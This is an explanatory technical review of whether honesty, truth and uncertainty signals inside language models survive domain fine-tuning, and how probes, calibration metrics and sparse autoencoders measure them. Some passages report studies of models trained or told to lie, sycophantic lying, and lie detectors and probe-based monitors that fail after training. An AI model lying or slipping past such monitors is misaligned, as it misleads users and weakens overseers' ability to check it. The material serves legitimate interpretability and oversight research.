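# Whether honesty and uncertainty signals survive when a general language model is specialised for one profession

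## Fine-tuning, hidden states and calibration

Developers usually build a language model for one profession by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on narrow material such as medical answers or legal text. The general model's internal computation contains signals that differ between true and false statements, between questions it can and cannot answer, and between requests it accepts and declines. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that produce these signals. Researchers have begun to measure what remains of the signals in the specialised model, and whether its confidence still matches how often it is right.

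In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. Every question in the set has an answer, so "I don't know" is never correct. The fine-tuned model tended to give a plausible answer whether or not one existed. It declined questions about invented concepts only 21 percentage points more often than answerable ones. On SelfAware, a broader set of unanswerable questions, the difference was 46 points, so the model had not stopped declining altogether. The comparison leaves out the model before medical training, so the size of the drop is unknown. For a related model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require chaining several facts, Shi and colleagues plot honesty over the course of training,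 and it falls steeply.

When a specialised model stops expressing uncertainty, training may have erased the internal difference between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, in which case nobody can recover that difference from the model. Alternatively, the difference may remain but no longer affect what the model writes. A monitor could then read it directly, or a light repair could reconnect it to the output. Shi and colleagues argue for the second explanation because the two kinds of question remain separable inside a fine-tuned model, but they examined their HotpotQA model, not their medical one.

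### From general model to specialist

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. It feeds the model text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines. The result is a base model, which continues text and answers questions only when an answer is a likely continuation. Instruction training then uses requests paired with good replies, and often human judgements about which of two replies is better. Shi and colleagues credit this stage with most of a model's readiness to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The model therefore acquires this readiness late, and from far less data than it used to learn facts.

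Domain fine-tuning most often reuses the pretraining objective on a smaller, chosen dataset. For each question $x$ with reference answer $y$, training raises

$$\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each answer token given the question and the answer so far. No term in this sum concerns doubt. If every reference answer is a flat statement, the sum grows as probability moves towards flat statements and away from "I am not sure", and it grows that way on questions the model would get wrong as well as on those it would get right. That pressure could silence a model without touching anything it computes before the final choice of words.

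Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For GPT-3, with 175 billion of them, each new task then needs its own 350-gigabyte copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper route. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one percent as many. For GPT-3, using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

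LoRA leaves the original weights alone, but it does not always preserve more of the original model than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics by decomposing each weight matrix into its singular vectors, the axes along which it acts, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly changed the existing axes, while LoRA added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old. Shrinking these after training recovered much of what the model had forgotten, with little loss of the new skill. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, but with other settings of the learning rate and of $\alpha$ it forgot more, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

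Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, go further against the usual view, finding that full fine-tuning caused less forgetting than LoRA for the same amount of learning, as long as it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small on mathematics, instructions and code, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics, across a range of learning rates. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured LoRA because they tested each method only at the learning rate that was best for the new task. Thinking Machines found no difference in how much the two methods learned on small and medium datasets with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but LoRA learned less once the data exceeded its capacity.

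These studies measured forgetting as a worse score on common-sense tests or a worse fit to pretraining text, and none measured honesty or confidence. Readers can therefore infer rather little about what happened to an honesty or uncertainty signal from whether an experiment used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The learning rate and dataset probably matter as much as that choice.

### The specialists of 2026

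Google builds its MedGemma family of medical models on its general Gemma 3 models. MedGemma comes in sizes of 4 and 27 billion parameters, and Google expects developers to adapt it further. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest model, which also accepts CT volumes, pathology slides and health records. Hospitals in China build their own medical models. Med-Go, from East Hospital in Shanghai, runs at more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere in the country, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

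Thomson is the largest documented effort to specialise a model for law. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started from the open Qwen3.5-397B model and updated all its weights for legal, tax and news work, checking at each stage whether it had lost older abilities. Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, reports that the publisher first used the model for bulk document review in its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, and kept other companies' general models for other tasks. Chen and colleagues distinguish their method from small-scale fine-tuning, so laboratory results from an 8-billion-weight model trained on one set of exam questions are a poor guide to the effects of a pipeline of this kind.

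Many institutions don't fine-tune. They write instructions for a general model or use retrieval-augmented generation, which lets the model search documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that connected the general model Qwen3-235B to its records system this way, and 1,028 staff used it over five months. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever honesty and uncertainty signals it had, though a prompt full of documents can change the readings of those signals on a given question.

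Fine-tuning and retrieval have different effects on what a model can answer. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B on 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. MedGemma, the medical model, got 53.3 percent right and Gemma, the general one, got 46.4 percent. Retrieved passages made no significant difference to either. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw the conclusion of a meta-analysis, AI judges rated MedGemma above Gemma when both worked from memory, but the advantage largely disappeared once both had source documents. The two studies reach different conclusions about the value of retrieval, possibly because their tasks and documents differed. Both found that medical training improves recall, and so changes which questions a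 model can answer.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, gave models a tool for searching the law in force. Several models that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text, including OpenThai 2.0 Legal, never used it. Neither did the general model Qwen3-8B, so the extra training cannot be the only cause.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

A model of this type processes text through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in this model, which the layer updates using the states of the tokens before it. The last layer's state for the latest token determines the probability of every possible next token. Doubt can be unvoiced rather than lost because the hidden states of the middle layers can contain a distinction that has little effect on these probabilities.

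Hidden states are points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many properties vary along something close to a straight line through it. The simplest way to find such a direction is to take the difference in means. Collect hidden states $h_i$, all from the same layer, for a set $P$ of examples with the property (answerable questions, for instance) and a set $N$ without it, and subtract one average from the other:

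$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Suppose the space had two dimensions, and the averages were (3, 1) for answerable questions and (1, 1) for unanswerable ones. Then $v$ is (2, 0). The score of a new hidden state is its dot product with $v$, so a state at (2.8, 5) scores 5.6. The midpoint between the averages scores 4, so the new question falls on the answerable side. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because the two averages are equal there.

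A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. The common form, logistic regression, computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and fits the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest. It can do better than the difference in means when the two groups are stretched or tilted in the space, since it looks for the best dividing plane and not only at the centres. It can also overfit, with thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few hundred examples, so only its score on examples held back from training counts. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many learned components at once, need no labels to begin with.

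A high probe score means that the information is present in linear form. Testing whether the model uses it requires adding or removing the corresponding direction during the computation and checking whether the answers change. The probe may also have detected a property that is only correlated with the intended one. If the unanswerable questions in a dataset all contain odd names or false premises, a probe can score well by detecting that oddness. Its score is then little evidence that it can detect an ordinary clinical question whose answer the model hasn't learned.

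### Honesty as two abilities

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed competing definitions of honesty in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* and settled on two requirements. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to distinguish what it knows from what it does not, and self-expression is its ability to convey what it knows faithfully in its output. A model that has doubts but does not voice them fails at self-expression, whereas losing the doubts themselves is a failure of self-knowledge.

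Researchers need a measurable definition of "knows" before they can test what a model knows. One approach gives all models the same questions and counts those from Wikipedia, say, as known because Wikipedia is in the training data. However, a model does not retain everything it was trained on, and Li and colleagues point out that some questions labelled as known will be unknown to it. The alternative is to sample several answers to each question from the model being tested and count the question as known if enough of them are right. These labels go out of date when the model changes. A model specialised for medicine can answer questions that the general model it was built from could not, so a researcher who reuses the old labels will mark some justified confidence as dishonest.

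Accuracy is different from honesty. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and says it does not know the other 40 is less accurate, but more honest, than one that answers 80 correctly and asserts 20 falsehoods in the same tone. Professional benchmarks mostly reward the second model. According to *When Confidence Fails* (2026), most medical question sets assume that the correct answer is always among the options, so abstaining can never be correct. The prompt in Buskila's test asked for only a single letter. MedGemma 4B gave 678 right answers and 595 wrong ones, nearly all in the same form. Asking each question three times did not help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, because the repeats agreed 99 percent of the time, as expected at a setting that removes almost all randomness. This kind of exam can show whether medical training made a model more accurate, but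 not whether it made the model less honest.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Even when a model must answer with a single letter, the probability it assigns to that letter carries some information about its confidence. The model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, but *When Confidence Fails* warns that this often differs from the probability. Either measure can be well or poorly calibrated. Calibration is perfect when confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct.

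Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take an invented clinical model that answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence.

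| Confidence bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30, which is very poor. A clinic that accepted every answer with confidence above 80 percent would accept 80 answers. Their average confidence would be 91 percent, but only 71 percent would be correct.

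The same model ranks its answers well, as measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's 58 right and 42 wrong answers form 2,436 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,893 of them and ties in 460, so the AUROC is (1,893 + 230) / 2,436, or 0.87.

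Relabelling a confidence of 0.95 as 0.90, 0.85 as 0.40 and 0.75 as 0.05 would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.87, because the order of the answers would not change. A model that gave every one of these answers a confidence of 0.58 would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Relabelling could not improve that AUROC, because good and bad answers would have the same confidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

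In real specialist models, ECE can also improve without an improvement in AUROC. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on the Spanish examination for medical residency posts. Their average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, but their accuracy ranged only from 0.62 to 0.76. MedGemma-27B had an ECE 0.026 lower than that of the general Gemma-3-27B. Its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower, but its average confidence was 4.7 points lower, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The two models' AUROCs differed by 0.002, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way, so the medical model was not measurably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

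## What it means for an internal signal to survive

ECE and AUROC, applied to a model's answers, describe its output. A claim that an internal signal survived fine-tuning is less definite because it can refer to any of four findings, and a model may show some without the others. The first is that a newly trained probe finds the signal in the specialised model. The second is that a probe trained on the general model still works on the specialised one. The third is that the signal still influences what the model writes, and the fourth is that the answers express it, for instance in statements of doubt.

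### Four tests

In the new-probe test, researchers train a fresh probe on the specialised model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the information is still present at that layer, but fine-tuning may have changed the signal, since the new probe may have found quite a different direction from the one in the general model. Failure is weak evidence that the information was lost. It may be in another layer or in a form that a linear boundary can't separate, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

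The old-probe test, or probe transfer, applies the general model's probe to the specialised model without retraining it. If the probe still works, roughly the same direction still separates the two groups, and a monitor built for the general model might keep working. If the old probe fails but a newly trained one succeeds, the signal has probably moved to a different direction. If both fail, linear probes can no longer detect the signal in that layer.

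The old probe can also succeed where the new one fails. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B played it under differently worded instructions, with no change to its weights. Under one wording, a new probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe carried over from another wording had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Both had classified unseen ally conversations perfectly. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always identical, so the training data doesn't determine which of them a probe will track.

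A researcher who trained a new probe for each condition would have concluded that the truth signal had reversed. But keeping the old probe isn't always safer. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game, probes trained on the version that stated the bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both probes.

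For the influence test, researchers either add the signal's direction to the hidden states (steering) or delete it. If the answers change, the model's output depends on what they altered. If the answers don't change after a deletion, the model may not use the signal, or the deletion may not have removed it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that deleting a single direction usually doesn't remove the information. Suppose a hidden state records the same fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deletion leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new probe can recover the fact from the second copy, and the model might too.

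Jiang saw this recovery in small models trained on tasks such as tracking brackets. To prevent it, Jiang deleted one probe direction after another until no linear probe beat chance, a method called iterative nullspace projection. Two small pretrained models, fine-tuned on such tasks, then lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy. They lost less than 3 percent when the same number of random directions was deleted. Some of the representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang deleted only one direction.

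Copying hidden states between models is another way to test influence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions given general chat training, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They copied hidden states from a true statement into a model processing a false one and checked whether its verdict moved towards "true". States from the base model almost always worked in the trained model, but states from the trained model often failed in the base model. The trained models could still use the old representations of facts and had also developed new ones that the base models couldn't use.

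The report test covers only the output: whether the model abstains, hedges or states low confidence where it should. This is the test that matters most to users. A pass doesn't prove that an internal knowledge-boundary signal produced the behaviour, because a model could learn to decline any question containing an unfamiliar name. A failure doesn't prove that the signal is gone, either. After training on HotpotQA made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less honest, Shi and colleagues' old and new probes both still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes cannot show whether the signal still influenced the model's answers.

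### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, hidden states have only two coordinates. In the general model, the states for answerable questions centre on (1, 0) and those for unanswerable questions on (−1, 0), so the centres are 2 apart. States vary around their group's centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis. The old probe takes the first coordinate as its score and labels a question answerable if the score is above zero.

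If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC depends only on $s$, the gap between the two average scores divided by their spread. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the textbook formula:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two states, each with its own scatter. In the example, $s = 2 / 0.5 = 4$, so the AUROC is about 0.998.

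Now let fine-tuning turn the gap to the direction (0.6, 0.8) without shortening it. The centres become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The old probe still uses only the first coordinate, where the gap has shrunk to 1.2, so $s$ is 2.4 and the AUROC is about 0.955. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.6. A new probe can use the whole gap and gets 0.998 again. Other rotations give these results:

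| Cosine between old and new directions | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| −0.6 | 0.045 | 0.998 |

In every row, the model keeps all the information. At a cosine of −0.6, the old probe ranks nearly every pair backwards, so it fails as a monitor even though the model still represents the distinction.

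Suppose that, in the example with a cosine of 0.6, fine-tuning also adds (3, 0) to every hidden state, perhaps because everything the model processes now has a clinical style. The old probe's scores all rise by 3, which leaves their order unchanged and the AUROC at 0.955. But the average scores are now 3.6 for answerable questions and 2.4 for unanswerable ones, both far above the threshold of zero, so the probe labels practically every question answerable. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy falls from 88 percent to 50 percent, which is chance. Moving the threshold to 3 restores the 88 percent. A study that reports only accuracy could therefore mistake this offset for a lost signal. If it reports only AUROC, it could miss that the probe flags almost no unanswerable questions.

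The cosine itself can mislead in a real model, where hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Add a third coordinate to the original example, with a scatter of only 0.01, and take a probe with weights (1, 0, 5). Its cosine with the true direction (1, 0, 0) is about 0.2, yet its AUROC is still 0.998, because the large third weight multiplies a number that barely changes. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting directions $u$ and $v$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

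$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

The corrected similarity between these two directions is 0.999. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using three general models from the Llama and Qwen families. The corrected similarity explained over 93 percent of the variation in AUROC in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent. They tested transfer between datasets within each model, not between a model and its fine-tuned version. Still, a low cosine between the truth directions before and after specialisation is poor evidence of damage unless the old probe's score has also fallen.

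### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

The title of the paper by Shi and colleagues says that fine-tuned models "know they don't know". An argument from probe results to that conclusion needs five premises:

1. A probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions using the specialised model's hidden states.
2. The hidden states make this separation possible, and the probe has not simply memorised its training examples.
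3. The probe detects answerability and not some other feature that accompanies it in the dataset.
4. The model uses this information when it answers.
5. Information that a model contains and uses in this way counts as knowledge.

A high score on unseen examples establishes only the first.

Control tasks help show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A linear probe got 97.2 percent right on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it could learn almost any labelling, and its accuracy on real parts of speech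 was little evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what selectivity measures. The control task's random tags depend on which word is present, and hidden states contain that information, so a good control score doesn't come from the probe alone. In its experiments, a probe that works by prompting the model looked the least selective by this measure, but another test gave the opposite result.

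More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed it. A study of unanswerable questions could likewise shuffle labels among questions of the same length or topic. Probe transfer also gives some protection, because an old probe cannot have memorised anything about the specialised model, but it doesn't protect against a misleading feature that was in the dataset from the start.

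Truth probes have often relied on such features. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's base model LLaMA 30b, using plain statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probes classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy, but only 37 to 41 percent on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely coincides with truth in simple statements.

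Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that the old probe was at fault. When they trained new probes on negated statements, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separated true from false as well as before. But their study also suggests that the underlying signal is fragile. Typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish all made true and false statements harder to separate, even for new probes trained on the altered text. This happened across four model families, and also on questions the model answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alterations are artificial, but clinical shorthand and legal drafting also differ from ordinary prose. If a probe does badly on a specialised model's clinical notes, the general model may therefore already have had the same weakness. Ruling that out requires testing the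 general model on the same notes.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one, and that a probe trained on a single subject picks up a mixture. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes for ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 when the model lied to agree with a user. But one probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, so the poor transfer did not mean that a general direction was missing. Steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along subject-specific directions improved them, so the model may not use the direction that is easiest to read across subjects.

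Training can also undermine detectors that work well on untrained behaviour. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning showed that they believed something other than what they said. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. This is a reason not to assume that a probe will keep working after training, although teaching a model to lie is a harsher change than teaching it medicine, and a failed detector doesn't prove that the information is gone.

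The hardest premise to support is that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, yet probes on one network identified it with 82 percent accuracy, the same as when the network was trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the network started from random vectors, accuracy fell to 60 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. A specialised model also starts from weights that contain many signals, and some may remain only because nothing in the new training removed them.

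Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied repeated deletion to BERT, an early language model trained to predict words from their context. Probes could identify where phrases begin and end with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, but erasing this information did not make word prediction worse. Erasing detailed parts of speech reduced prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 56 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much word prediction depended on the information. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since this experiment erased them only from the final layer.

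Jayabahu found a similar mismatch with truth. In the Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to answer every rival falsely, a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly. Yet adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A stronger intervention changed many answers in a Qwen2.5-14B model, but it may have favoured one answer regardless of which was true. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of the input rather than anything resembling a belief.

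Whether readable, usable information counts as knowledge is partly a philosophical question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to be right, and coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change whether the model treats it as true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. The standards don't require the model to state the belief, so a model that never expresses doubt could still have something like knowledge of its limits. The new and old probes of Shi and colleagues mainly provide evidence about accuracy. They make it likely that fine-tuning preserved a usable distinction, but saying that the model "knows" its limits would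 also require evidence of coherence and use.

### Hard cases

A signal may move to another layer during fine-tuning. If the probe for layer 14 then fails but a new one succeeds at layer 20, a monitor attached to layer 14 is useless, although the model may work as before. The refusal direction can shift in this way after domain training. Even without fine-tuning, a signal may have no single location. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the layer where a probe worked best was several layers above the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm. Researchers should therefore search all layers before concluding that a signal is lost. They should choose the best layer on separate data, because the highest of 32 scores will be high partly by luck.

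A signal can survive on general questions but fail within the specialty, and this loss is harder to notice. Suppose a probe is right on 95 percent of 900 general questions and 50 percent of 100 medical ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.5 percent, but it is useless to a hospital. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports subject-specific truth directions, which make such a partial loss plausible. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA but tested their probes on FalseQA, a separate set of questions with false premises, so their result does not rule it out. A proper test would use questions from the specialty and relabel those the model learned to answer during fine-tuning.

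Retraining can also bring a behaviour back quickly, as when abstention returned in the HotpotQA model after 60 training steps. The ability may have been dormant, or the model may have learned it again from the new examples. One test is to give the same 60 steps to a base model that never learned to abstain. If it improves just as fast, the speed of recovery is no evidence of dormancy. Another is to retrain on unanswerable questions from one subject and look for abstention in subjects the new examples don't cover. The two explanations could both be partly right, if the knowledge-boundary signal survived but the model had to relearn its connection to the words "I don't know".

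## Reading a specialised model with a feature dictionary from the general one

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a broader view of what fine-tuning changed than probes, which can only test for properties that a researcher has already chosen and labelled. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python code or a particular disease. Training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute, and a popular general model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, so researchers often reuse a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning. The reused dictionary usually still reconstructs the hidden states well, but the features active on a given token can be quite different from those active in the general model.

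### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary from the hidden state $h$:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}$$

A feature dictionary contains far more features than a hidden state has coordinates. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

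A sparsity rule then sets nearly all the scores to zero. TopK, the rule in that dictionary, keeps only the 100 highest. JumpReLU, another common rule, learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature fires on a token if its value $f_i$ is not zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

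$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, over many tokens,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. TopK dictionaries don't need the second term, because the TopK rule already limits that number.

In a two-dimensional example, a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, and only the highest-scoring feature fires. For the state (3, 4.2), the scores are 3, 4.2 and 5.16, so the third feature fires and the reconstruction is about (3.10, 4.13), which is close to the original. If fine-tuning moves the state to (4.2, 1), the scores become 4.2, 1 and 3.32. The first feature now fires instead, and the reconstruction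 is (4.2, 0), which loses the second coordinate.

The training objective doesn't require features to be meaningful. Researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, or have a language model do it. A model also has no single correct dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different random starts, learn substantially different features.

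### The transfer test

To test whether a dictionary transfers, researchers freeze it, run the fine-tuned model on some text and pass the hidden states through the encoder and decoder. They commonly score the result in two ways. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the overall spread of the hidden states:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - \hat{h})}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and negative for anything worse. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its hidden states at that layer. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with reconstructions and $L_0$ the loss with zeros in their place, it is

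$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

Neither score depends on which features fire, so that needs a separate comparison.

Researchers first ran this test in 2024, on base models and the versions of them with general chat training. They trained one dictionary on a middle layer of each model, then tried both on the chat model, using general text:

| Chat model | Dictionary from | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Features firing per token |
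|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary and the chat model's own score almost equally on loss recovered, partly because the score's baseline is so poor. Setting a middle layer's activations to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and any reasonable reconstruction avoids most of that increase. The base model's dictionary added 0.10 to the normal loss, 25% more than the 0.08 added by the chat model's own. The gap in explained variance is wider. On Qwen1.5, one dictionary is better on loss recovered and the other on explained variance.

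These figures leave out tokens with exceptionally long hidden-state vectors, most of which are start-of-text markers or line breaks. They made up about 0.2 percent of tokens in Mistral-7B's chat version, but including them cut the variance explained by the base dictionary from 60.9 to 32.2 percent and multiplied its average squared error by more than 500. Training the dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used to train one from scratch, largely solved the problem and raised explained variance to 65.4 percent.

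The base dictionary failed on Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers, probably because the weights of that model's base and chat versions differ far more than usual.

A small follow-up came closer to professional specialisation by testing a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, using dictionaries from the base models. For Mistral, explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and the loss added by the reconstructions rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. In a sample of 1,000 features, the correlation between a feature's values before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.958. For Gemma, explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27 and the average correlation was 0.39. About a tenth of the sampled Gemma features still correlated above 0.8, so some features can apparently keep working even when the dictionary as a whole fails.

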